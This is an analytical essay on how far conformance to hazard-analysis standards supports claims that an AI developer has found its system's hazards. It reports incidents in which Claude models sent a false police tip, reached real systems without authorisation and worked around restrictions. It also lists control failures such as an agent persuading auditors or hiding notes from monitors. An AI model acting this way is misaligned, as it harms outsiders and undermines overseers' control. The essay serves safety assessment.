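All four records could therefore omit the hazard, for different reasons. The functional analysis gives the most specific prompt for finding hazards but defines harm most narrowly, while ISO/IEC 42001 does almost the reverse. A developer who used the functional analysis with ISO/IEC 42001's broader definition of harm would be more likely to identify the hazard than one who conformed to either alone.

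However, an incident doesn't prove that the hazard was missing from the list. A team might have recorded it, rated it as low and accepted it. Many companies' risk criteria would allow that for a hazard with minimal expected impact. The instructions to Claude forbade purchases, which suggests that somebody had thought about what it might do on live websites. Perhaps nobody thought of forms, or somebody did and considered them harmless, like a search box. An outsider can't tell which, and the two cases need different remedies.

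### What a team could have known in July

The false tip seems obvious in hindsight, so a fair back-test should use only what a team could have known by 18 July. That excludes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, because Anthropic didn't report them until 30 July.

Some warning signs had already appeared. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Like email, a web form lets a model send something to a stranger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the summer's hacking incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system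 cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

These warnings fit the other cases in the October report better than they fit the tip to the police. Anthropic calls most of those cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Claude faced no such restriction in the case of the tip. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently just producing example content. A team that had written "the model works around restrictions" on its list would have anticipated most of the cases in the report, but not the tip.

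The National Academies check for hindsight by looking at whether similar organisations had foreseen the same thing, but that check can be applied only roughly here. Bot Mutiny mentions that during a test in May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites by guessing, and that OpenAI agents broke into sites including some run by the Australian government. If none of these developers had listed such hazards, it would be unfair to single one out as careless.

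An assessor with access to the developer's files can avoid most of the hindsight by using a dated hazard list. Suppose the developer finished its list in March. The assessor picks ten incidents that became public at other companies after March and looks for an entry that matches each one. Someone other than the developer should judge the matches, because the developer could count a vague entry such as "unintended model behaviour" as a match for all ten. The assessor would learn more from a score of seven out of ten than from the developer's certificate, but the score wouldn't measure coverage, because publicised incidents are an unusual sample of hazards.

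### Why conformance says less about trained models

In both the payment agent and the false tip cases, nobody had fully stated what the model was supposed to do. Claude's instructions listed five things it must not do and left the rest to the model. Most of what a model could do on a web page was neither intended nor forbidden, so a HAZOP team had nothing definite to compare the model's behavior with.

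A developer can partly fix this by listing what the model may do. If the intent is "read the page, follow links and do nothing else", every form submission is a deviation, and a HAZOP team would have a much better chance of finding it. But the evaluation would no longer measure how well the model fills in forms, which may have been its purpose.

Another weakness is that teams usually define the scope of a hazard analysis by the system's intended purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude reached real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right, and a hazard analysis for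 ordinary customers could reasonably leave the behaviour out. But the consequences fell on the owners of the systems Claude entered, who were not customers.

A test can affect people outside it even when nothing is misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber testing then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The test was itself the hazardous activity, and a team that treats testing purely as a way to find hazards may never list it among the activities to analyse.

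Developers' own use of their models can fall outside the scope in the same way. One of the October cases, in which Claude reached data without paying the fee, happened while an Anthropic researcher was working on a statistics project. Published risk reports may also omit such incidents. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covers only autonomous model actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, so a report with that scope could properly leave out every false form a model submitted.

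Models also change quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 2026) reported that the models' cyber abilities were catching top researchers off guard and forcing them to reinvent their security protocols. A valve doesn't gain new abilities between two reviews, but a new model can make an evaluation much more dangerous without any change to the evaluation's documentation. A team reviewing the paperwork would find nothing to update.

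Testing the new model first helps, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that restrictions were circumvented in less than 0.01% of completions in the company's monitoring. At a rate of one in 10,000, a team that ran 300 trials before its workshop would have a 97% chance of seeing no cases (0.9999³⁰⁰). The team could then truthfully write "not observed in testing" and go on to the next hazard.

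### How frontier developers look for hazards

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but don't describe any systematic method for identifying hazards. Developers may use other methods to identify hazards that they don't publish.

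Mylius tried one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

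The test case was an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak its secrets. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, with monitoring software and human auditors to catch the agent. Mylius's analysis produced several additional ways for the protection to fail:

- Staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure.
- A bug stops the software from properly erasing the agent's memory between tasks.
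- The agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is fine.
- The agent hides notes to itself in files that it is allowed to edit.

These findings are useful, particularly the first, which a team looking only at the software would probably miss, but they are modest evidence about coverage. Korbak and colleagues hadn't meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. Mylius also took a list of 18 hazards as given and looked for what could cause one of them. The exercise therefore shows that STPA can add causes to a list of hazards, but not that it finds hazards missing from the list.

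STPA would do quite well in a back-test on the false tip, as long as the team drew the right diagram. "Submit a form" is a control action, and the team would find the problem by asking whether that action could cause a hazard. But Mylius put the internet outside the system's boundary, left out pre-deployment testing, and listed six losses that all fall on the AI company. These choices were sensible for a demonstration about stolen secrets, and Mylius notes that a full analysis may include other people's losses. A team that copied them for a web evaluation would produce a systematic analysis that omitted the police.

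Mylius argues that without a systematic method it is impossible to be highly certain that no significant risk has been missed. The back-test doesn't contradict this, but a systematic method clearly isn't enough on its own. Experiments that no standard prescribes also reveal some hazards. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, to make abstract threats concrete enough for others to measure. A workshop with good guide words might not have identified these behaviours.

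In a broader assessment, developers scored low on what they promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for risk identification ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic at 26%.

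| Part of risk identification | What earns a high score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks | Covering the main risk areas and explaining any exclusions | Best coverage 63% (OpenAI); only three companies scored above 10% for explaining exclusions |
| Unknown risks | Committing to a process for discovering new kinds of risk | All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% |
| Risk modelling | Working out how a risk could lead to harm | Best score 41% (Meta); the lowest was 4% |

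The middle row matters most for a claim about coverage. Most of the companies track between two and four areas, typically including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even a careful search within those areas can't reveal that another area is missing. A false police tip fits none of them, but the documents are about catastrophes, so the omission is hardly a fault.

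Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not what they do or how well they do it. A developer gets no credit for searching widely for new risks unless its framework promises to, and would score well if it promised a lot and did little. This choice affects the rankings. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but far behind it in an assessment by AI Lab Watch that counts more than the frameworks. The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 26%.

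The 16% figure means that the frameworks give very little support to a claim that a developer looks for hazards outside the usual categories. A developer who makes that claim should have another document to support it. An assessor shouldn't read the figure as the share of hazards that developers find.

### Whether the next review would have caught it

A defender of the standards could reply that the first list of hazards isn't expected to be complete. ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement, auditors return every year, and under MIL-STD-882E the search for hazards continues for the life of the system. On this view, a conforming organisation may miss a hazard once but will find it at its next review.

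The dates give this reply some support.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to a real system during a test |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three hacking incidents, but not the one from January |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has run automated monitors over recent internal evaluations |
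| 9 September | Anthropic reports a search of about 481 million transcripts |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police |

A review found the tip 72 days after Claude submitted it, slightly sooner than the shortest interval between Anthropic's risk reports, which are published every three to six months. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have been slower, because Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, which would put the next annual visit around January 2027. Even then, an auditor who samples documents would be unlikely to open that transcript.

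But the review was a special examination of the models' activity, begun in July, rather than a routine one, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) notes that neither the police nor Anthropic knew the tip existed until the company came across it in its own logs, so a review that relied on complaints would have had no complaint to act on.

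Several earlier searches had also looked for something else. The monitoring that Anthropic reported on 31 August covered evaluations of unreleased models and looked for escapes from closed test environments or faults in them, but Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and sent the tip through a website it was allowed to visit. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident because, according to Anthropic, the search for transcripts with internet access had left out the set it belonged to. Staff noticed that set only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. A review has a limited scope, like the original analysis, and can leave out the same things.

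An effective review still leaves people exposed until it takes place. Suppose an evaluation visits 1,000 web pages a day and one visit in 10,000 ends with a false message being sent. A review after 72 days would come after about seven such messages, and an annual one after about 36. That may be tolerable if the messages are false tips that go to spam, but at the same rate the payment agent could make about 36 payments to fraudsters before an annual review. A more capable model could do greater damage on its first attempt.

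The reply is therefore strongest for hazards that cause small harms, leave a record and turn up in a search that someone has reason to run. An assessor can check whether a developer's reviews could find such hazards by asking when staff last read transcripts of what the models did, which transcripts they left out and what they were searching for.

The same applies to the fixes. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. This protects outsiders from hazards in those evaluations, including hazards nobody has listed. Anthropic also built tools that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked all the described cases when the company tested them. That was also a back-test, since it used the incidents the tools were built to stop. A harder test would be whether the tools, as they existed the day before the next incident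 at any company, would have blocked it.

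## Calculate how far conformance should raise confidence

Assessors usually have some idea of how good a developer's hazard analysis is likely to be before they learn whether it followed a standard. Learning that it did should raise their confidence only if good analyses conform more often than poor ones. If almost all analyses conform, it should raise their confidence very little.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

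likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if coverage is adequate ÷ probability of the evidence if coverage is inadequate

A ratio of 1 leaves the assessor's confidence unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower one reduces it. The assessor first has to define an adequate list, for example as one that includes at least 90% of the weighted hazards.

### A worked example with invented numbers

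All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assessor thinks, from experience with similar developers, that 30% of hazard analyses have adequate coverage. Of the adequate analyses, 95% conform to the relevant standard. So do 80% of the inadequate ones, because conforming mostly takes organisation and good records. Out of 1,000 analyses, the assessor would expect this:

| | Adequate coverage | Inadequate coverage | Total |
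|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 285 | 560 | 845 |
| Doesn't conform | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 845 analyses that conform, 285 (about 34%) have adequate coverage, so conformance raises the assessor's confidence from 30% to 34%. Of the 155 that don't conform, only 15 have adequate coverage, so non-conformance lowers confidence to about 10%.

The likelihood ratio for conformance is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. To apply it to a different starting probability, the assessor converts that probability to odds, multiplies by 1.19 and converts the result back to a probability. An assessor who started at 60% would end at 64%.

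Now suppose a separate team searches the same system and finds no serious hazard missing from the list. Even an adequate list has gaps, so this might happen only 60% of the time when coverage is adequate. It might happen 10% of the time when coverage is inadequate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The search would then find no missing hazard for 180 of the adequate analyses and 70 of the inadequate ones, so this result raises the assessor's confidence from 30% to 72%.

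An assessor who learns both facts ends up about 75% confident, assuming that the search result doesn't depend on conformance once coverage is known. Learning of conformance after the search result adds three percentage points, compared with about 42 for learning the search result second.

### Why non-conformance tells the assessor more

In the example, conformance multiplies the odds of adequate coverage by 1.19, while non-conformance divides them by 4. Most analyses conform, so the assessor learns little when this one does. Non-conformance is less common, and it happens four times as often among inadequate analyses as among adequate ones, so the assessor learns more from it.

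Across all 1,000 analyses, the assessor's average confidence after the check must still be 30%, because checking conformance doesn't improve anyone's hazard list. If the assessor becomes much more confident whenever a developer conforms, then failures to conform must either lower that confidence a lot or be common.

Outsiders seldom see the more informative result, a failed audit, because companies announce only their certificates. The fall to 10% applies only to an analysis that someone checked and found not to conform, and a small firm without a certificate may never have applied for one. The reason for the failure also affects how much an assessor can infer about coverage. An assessor has good reason to expect missing hazards if a HAZOP left out half the guide words, but little reason if it only lacks a signature.

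The asymmetry can also run the other way. If the independent search finds a serious missing hazard, the assessor's confidence falls from 30% to 16%, a smaller change than the rise to 72%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar reversal in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. A clean result is informative only when a bad model would probably have failed. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at a certain rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1% and the test has 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Once the higher rate falls below about one in 750, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

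### What would make conformance more telling

A standard that is harder to meet makes conformance better evidence only if it is harder for inadequate analyses in particular. The table shows more invented figures, each starting from a confidence of 30%.

| Change to the standard or audit | Adequate analyses that conform | Inadequate analyses that conform | Confidence after conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
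| None | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| More signatures required | 76% | 64% | 34% |
| Separate analysis of updates, outages and manual reruns required | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| The same, and the auditor repeats part of the analysis | 85% | 20% | 65% |

Good and poor analyses fail a requirement for extra signatures at the same rate, so the requirement adds work but no evidence. The other two changes require a developer to do work that uncovers hazards, or an auditor to look for them. However, 15% of the adequate analyses fail under the strictest version.

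These percentages would be more useful if someone measured them. A certifier could take some hazard files, remove several known serious hazards from half of them, and count how many altered and unaltered files its auditors passed. A regulator could compare later incidents at companies that conformed with those at companies that didn't. It would have to allow for other differences, because conforming companies may also have larger safety teams.

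Kaur asks for something similar in red-teaming. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. But if the attackers succeed against 90% of both, a failure is no evidence of which kind of model they faced. Kaur recommends checking how good a procedure is with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur also wants an estimate of how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model, which is harder to get.

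The same applies to the independent search in the example. A team that spends only an afternoon on it may find nothing whether the list is good or bad. The assessor could delete a few serious entries from the team's copy of the hazard list and see whether the team finds them.

More certificates don't help much either. If a developer had five, each with a ratio of 1.19, and the assessor treated them as independent, confidence would rise from 30% to only 50%. Even that is too high, because the auditors would probably have read many of the same documents.

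### Estimating coverage from two lists

If two teams have separately listed the hazards of the same system, an assessor can estimate coverage without guessing how often good analyses conform. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

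MacGregor's comparison of HAZOP with a rival method has weaknesses, but its numbers can show how this works. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 causes, and the rival method produced 93. Five of the HAZOP team's causes weren't among the 93, so 53 were on both lists. The HAZOP team therefore found 53 of the 93, or 57%. If those 93 are typical of all the causes at the facility, the team found about 57% of the total.

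A formula by Chapman does the same calculation with a correction for small numbers:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of items on both. For the heavy oil facility, the formula gives 59 × 94 ÷ 54 − 1, or about 102 causes. Together the two lists contain 98 different causes, so the estimate implies that about four causes are on neither list. MacGregor's figures allow the same calculation for the other two facilities.

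| Facility | HAZOP causes | Rival causes | On both lists | Estimated total | Share found by HAZOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 58 | 93 | 53 | 102 | 57% |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 | 59 | 135 | 50% |
| Delayed coking unit | 541 | 1,470 | 446 | 1,783 | 30% |

The figure of 59 for the gas well relies on MacGregor's notes, which mention eight items that only the HAZOP team found. The HAZOP figure for the coking unit counts each matched cause once. All of these figures are shares of causes, not of weighted hazards.

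### When two teams miss the same hazards

Chapman's formula assumes that the teams search independently, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that the system doesn't change between the searches. The second condition rarely holds in hazard analysis. Any team looking at the payment agent would think of forged invoices, while few would think of the agent editing the supplier register.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 60 are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each of two teams finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 58 hazards, and about 49 are on both. The formula gives an estimated total of 69 instead of 100, so each team appears to have found 85% of the hazards when it has found 58%. The searches look thorough because the lists overlap so much, but almost all of the shared hazards are easy ones.

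The estimate can also be too high when two teams use methods that suit different hazards, because their lists then overlap less than independent lists would. This may have happened with the five causes that only the heavy oil facility's staff knew about.

With two similar teams, shared blind spots are the more likely problem, so an assessor can trust a low estimate more than a high one. If the estimate is that a developer found 50% of the hazards, the true figure is probably no higher, but an estimate of 95% may be high only because both teams missed the same hazards.

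AI tools may make this worse. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in what they criticise as well as how they word it. Overlap rose even between reviews that a detector didn't flag as AI-written, so AI use may explain only part of the change. But two hazard teams that ask the same language model for ideas may well get many of the same suggestions. An assessor should ask what tools each team used before treating their agreement as evidence of coverage.

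The formula is also misleading when one list is empty, because it then returns the length of the other list. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI assistants, applies it to a review in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The estimated total is 12, which would mean that the second reviewer missed nothing.

### What happened when people tried it

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more thoroughly than safety engineers have. The software engineers have several inspectors read the same document, then estimate how many defects remain.

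El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. When two able inspectors looked for defects that were all equally easy to find, the typical error of Chapman's formula was zero. When two thirds of the defects were hard to find, the typical estimate was 53% too low. The formula was still better than the five alternatives for its intended use, deciding whether to inspect the document again. A low estimate can lead to the right decision if it is still high enough to show that the inspectors missed too many defects.

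Tests on real documents gave similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and the paper recommends none of the formulas for fewer than four inspectors because they weren't accurate enough. With three inspectors, one of the better formulas gave estimates that were typically 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimates and proposes correcting them with a factor based on experience. A developer with a new kind of AI agent has little experience to base such a factor on.

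Few people seem to have used the method outside research. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most of the software studies evaluated the formulas and that the field needed reports of practical use.

One of the few tests on hazards comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) studied two contractors competing to supply the same equipment for a military vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and they spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety work. Independent safety auditors compared their hazard logs halfway through this phase and at its end.

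| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 68 | 67% and 49% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 85% and 87% |

The halfway figures leave out hazards from optional features that the Ministry later dropped. At the end, the Ministry's assessor judged that both contractors had exceeded the minimum safety requirement. Yet at the halfway point, when one contractor had found only about half of the estimated hazards, either could truthfully have said that it was working to the standard. Either could have made the same claim at the end, although the estimates were very different by then.

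The comparison also revealed possible omissions. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. The Ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed. A buyer with two bidders can do the same at little extra cost, since it is already paying for two analyses.

Matching the lists took judgment. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had three separate hazards: a stressful working environment, poor training and poor technical manuals. The auditors' decisions about such cases change both the overlap and the estimate. Some differences between the lists also arose because the contractors had designed different equipment. The contractors gave different severities to 12 of the 35 hazards that were on both final lists. In two cases, one contractor rated the possible accident negligible and the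 other catastrophic. An assessor who wants a weighted estimate would have to settle these disagreements first.

AI red-teamers more often report what they found than estimate what they missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures how many different vulnerabilities a red-teaming system finds per unit of time and how many of six threat categories it triggers. A system that triggers all six gets a full coverage score, but it may have found only one vulnerability in a category that contains fifty. Two red teams working separately on the same model could compare their findings to estimate how many vulnerabilities both missed, though the same cautions about shared blind spots apply.

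### When the AI system changes between searches

Biologists can't simply combine two catches if many fish left the lake and others arrived between the catches. Hazard analysts have the same problem when a developer replaces the model between two searches.

Suppose the payment agent has 50 hazards and each of two teams finds 40 of them. If they work independently on the same version, about 32 hazards will be on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 50, which is correct. Now suppose the developer updates the model between the two searches, removing ten hazards and creating ten others. Only about 26 hazards will now be on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 61, although neither version had more than 50. Each team found 80% of the hazards in the version it studied, but the estimate implies that each found only about 65%.

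This error goes in the opposite direction from the one caused by shared blind spots, but the two won't necessarily cancel out. The simplest remedy is to have both teams search the same fixed version, with the same permissions and instructions, and to repeat the search after a major update. Even then, the developer may replace that version before the teams finish comparing their lists.

### What finding rates can add

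A developer without a second team can record how often testing turns up something new. As an alternative to comparing two teams, Caseley and colleagues suggest tracking when a project identifies its hazards. For AI systems that people can test many times, statisticians have a more exact method, Good–Turing estimation. It divides the number of kinds of event that testers have seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The result estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

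For example, a company runs 1,000 realistic invoices through the payment agent. Most go through correctly, several kinds of failure occur repeatedly, and six other kinds occur once each. The estimated chance that the next invoice will produce a new kind of failure is 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices a week, the company should be ready for new kinds of failure soon after launch.

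This estimate measures the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered defect, not the share of hazards found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The estimate, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer shouldn't present a single estimate as a guaranteed maximum.

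*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a firmer guarantee. Its method calculates an upper limit after every test, and all the limits hold at once with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. With the ordinary method, developers who keep checking and stop at the first good result may be relying on a chance result.

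Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding agent sessions, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would produce a new kind of failure. That is modest assurance for so much testing, but it provides more information about what is missing than a certificate does.

The result depends on what counts as new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found that when it split its items very finely, nearly every one was new and the rate stayed close to 100%. A developer could get the opposite result by filing every failure under "wrong payment". Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing safeguards wouldn't deal with it. Under that rule, a fraudulent payment made after the agent has edited the supplier register is new, even if the team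 already has a safeguard against forged invoices.

The tests must also resemble real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a different mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how the mixes differ. Fraudsters will change their invoices once they learn what works, so last month's invoices may be a poor guide to next month's. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same statistics to machine learning systems in use, and also considers situations the developer has seen too rarely to rely on. This could help a company notice, for example, that invoices in foreign currencies are becoming common when it has tested only a handful.

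A low finding rate doesn't indicate how bad the next surprise will be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't deal with a very unlikely failure that would do enormous harm. According to Kaur, 520 clean tests show with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about one in 174, assuming the tests are independent. For rare catastrophes, an assessor has to rely on other evidence, such as limits on what the system can do.

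The finding rate applies only to the model version that was tested. Suppose testers find nine new kinds of failure in the first 1,000 runs, three in the next 1,000 and none in the third. The developer then installs a new model, and testers find seven in the next 1,000 runs. The developer has to restart the count for the new model, because the earlier decline was evidence about the old one. An assessor should therefore ask for the finding rate by version, with the number of tests and the date of each update.

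## State conformance in a safety case

A developer that has done a HAZOP might write in its safety case that "all significant hazards have been identified" and cite the HAZOP report as evidence. The report supports the weaker claim that the team carried out the search properly. The stronger claim needs evidence about the list of hazards itself, such as a second team's search, the rate at which tests still produce new kinds of failure, or a comparison with incidents at other companies.

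Some safety cases avoid the stronger claim by referring only to "identified" hazards. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned about diagrams that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and then refer the reader to the hazard log. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeated the warning to an audience of nuclear engineers. Kelly objected that the argument about the controls is seldom so simple. The word "identified" causes a further problem, because a developer with five hazards in its log could make the claim as truthfully as one with fifty.

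### Evidence about the process and about the product

Process evidence concerns how people did the work, and product evidence concerns what they produced, which in hazard identification is the hazard list. Attendance records and certificates are process evidence. If a second team finds a hazard missing from the list, that finding is product evidence.

Critics of process evidence argue that people can follow a procedure carefully and still produce something unsafe. Among other things, they criticize safety integrity levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop a component. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about these levels and cite John McDermid's 2001 paper *Software safety: where's the evidence?* A team can apply every technique that a level calls for without anyone measuring how often the software fails. If the team misses a hazard, it may also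 set the level too low, as with the software grades in MIL-STD-882E.

Auditors can make this worse. At the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, warns in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* against building an argument by going through a standard clause by clause, because a team can lose sight of whether the argument would convince anyone that the particular aircraft is safe.

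Feakins and colleagues, who include the York researcher Ibrahim Habli, also defend process evidence. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines passed their tests. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for relying on tests just before release. They argue that a safety case should also cover earlier decisions, such as which training data to remove or whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read. Hilton and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had implied that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that these arguments matter more for more capable systems, because a more capable and opaque system depends more on the people around it.

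The case for using conformance as evidence is strongest for rare and novel failures. Before release, a system has no incident record, and tests that find no failures can't rule out very rare ones. How carefully people designed the system and looked for hazards may then be most of the available evidence, but that doesn't make it strong evidence. Developers of new AI models also lack anything comparable to the decades of flights that aircraft engineers can use to judge which practices worked.

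A poor process can undermine the product evidence too. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors that persistent faults in a safety case point to underlying problems with how the company produces such cases. If the payment company doesn't track versions, its second team may examine last month's agent and its testers may use the wrong permissions. Both sets of results could look excellent but provide little evidence about the agent that goes into service.

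Process evidence therefore works best as support for particular product evidence. The company might present the second team's findings with records of which version the team examined, who took part and whether they had seen the first list. A reader could then judge how much the findings are worth. Evidence of conformance alone adds little, and in the earlier invented example it raised confidence by only four percentage points.

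### When safety work can't change anyone's mind

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in everyday safety work and, with hindsight, in accidents.

Suppose the payment company announces a launch date and holds its HAZOP the week before. The managers will feel reassured if the team finds nothing serious, and if it does find something, they will add a line to the user manual and launch anyway. The HAZOP can't affect the decision to launch, so it gives them no good reason to feel more confident, even if the team follows IEC 61882 perfectly.

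One precaution is to write down before the study which findings would delay the launch. If the managers can't name any, an assessor should give little weight to the reassurance they draw from a clean result. The worksheets may still be useful to an outside reader who is free to say no to the launch, even if the study's sponsors ignored them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection to safety cases in general, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since a company that starts writing its case after choosing the launch date has an obvious reason to leave out unfavorable evidence.

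### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. British military regulations had required a safety case for the aircraft since 2002, and the contractor BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed one the year before the accident.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from a hot-air duct close to the fuel system, was in both groups. BAE Systems nevertheless gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed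 off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later rated H73 as tolerable.

The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was on the list, and the worst failures came after the analysts had identified it. But they missed the most likely way for fuel to reach the duct. During refuelling, a valve could release fuel that ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through joints and seals. According to the Military Aviation Authority, crews had already seen fuel escape from this valve, and both the valve and the duct were working as designed on the day of the accident.

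The manual also lists statements in the safety case that were wrong.

| The safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

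The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base could probably have corrected all three statements in an afternoon. According to Haddon-Cave, none of them had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

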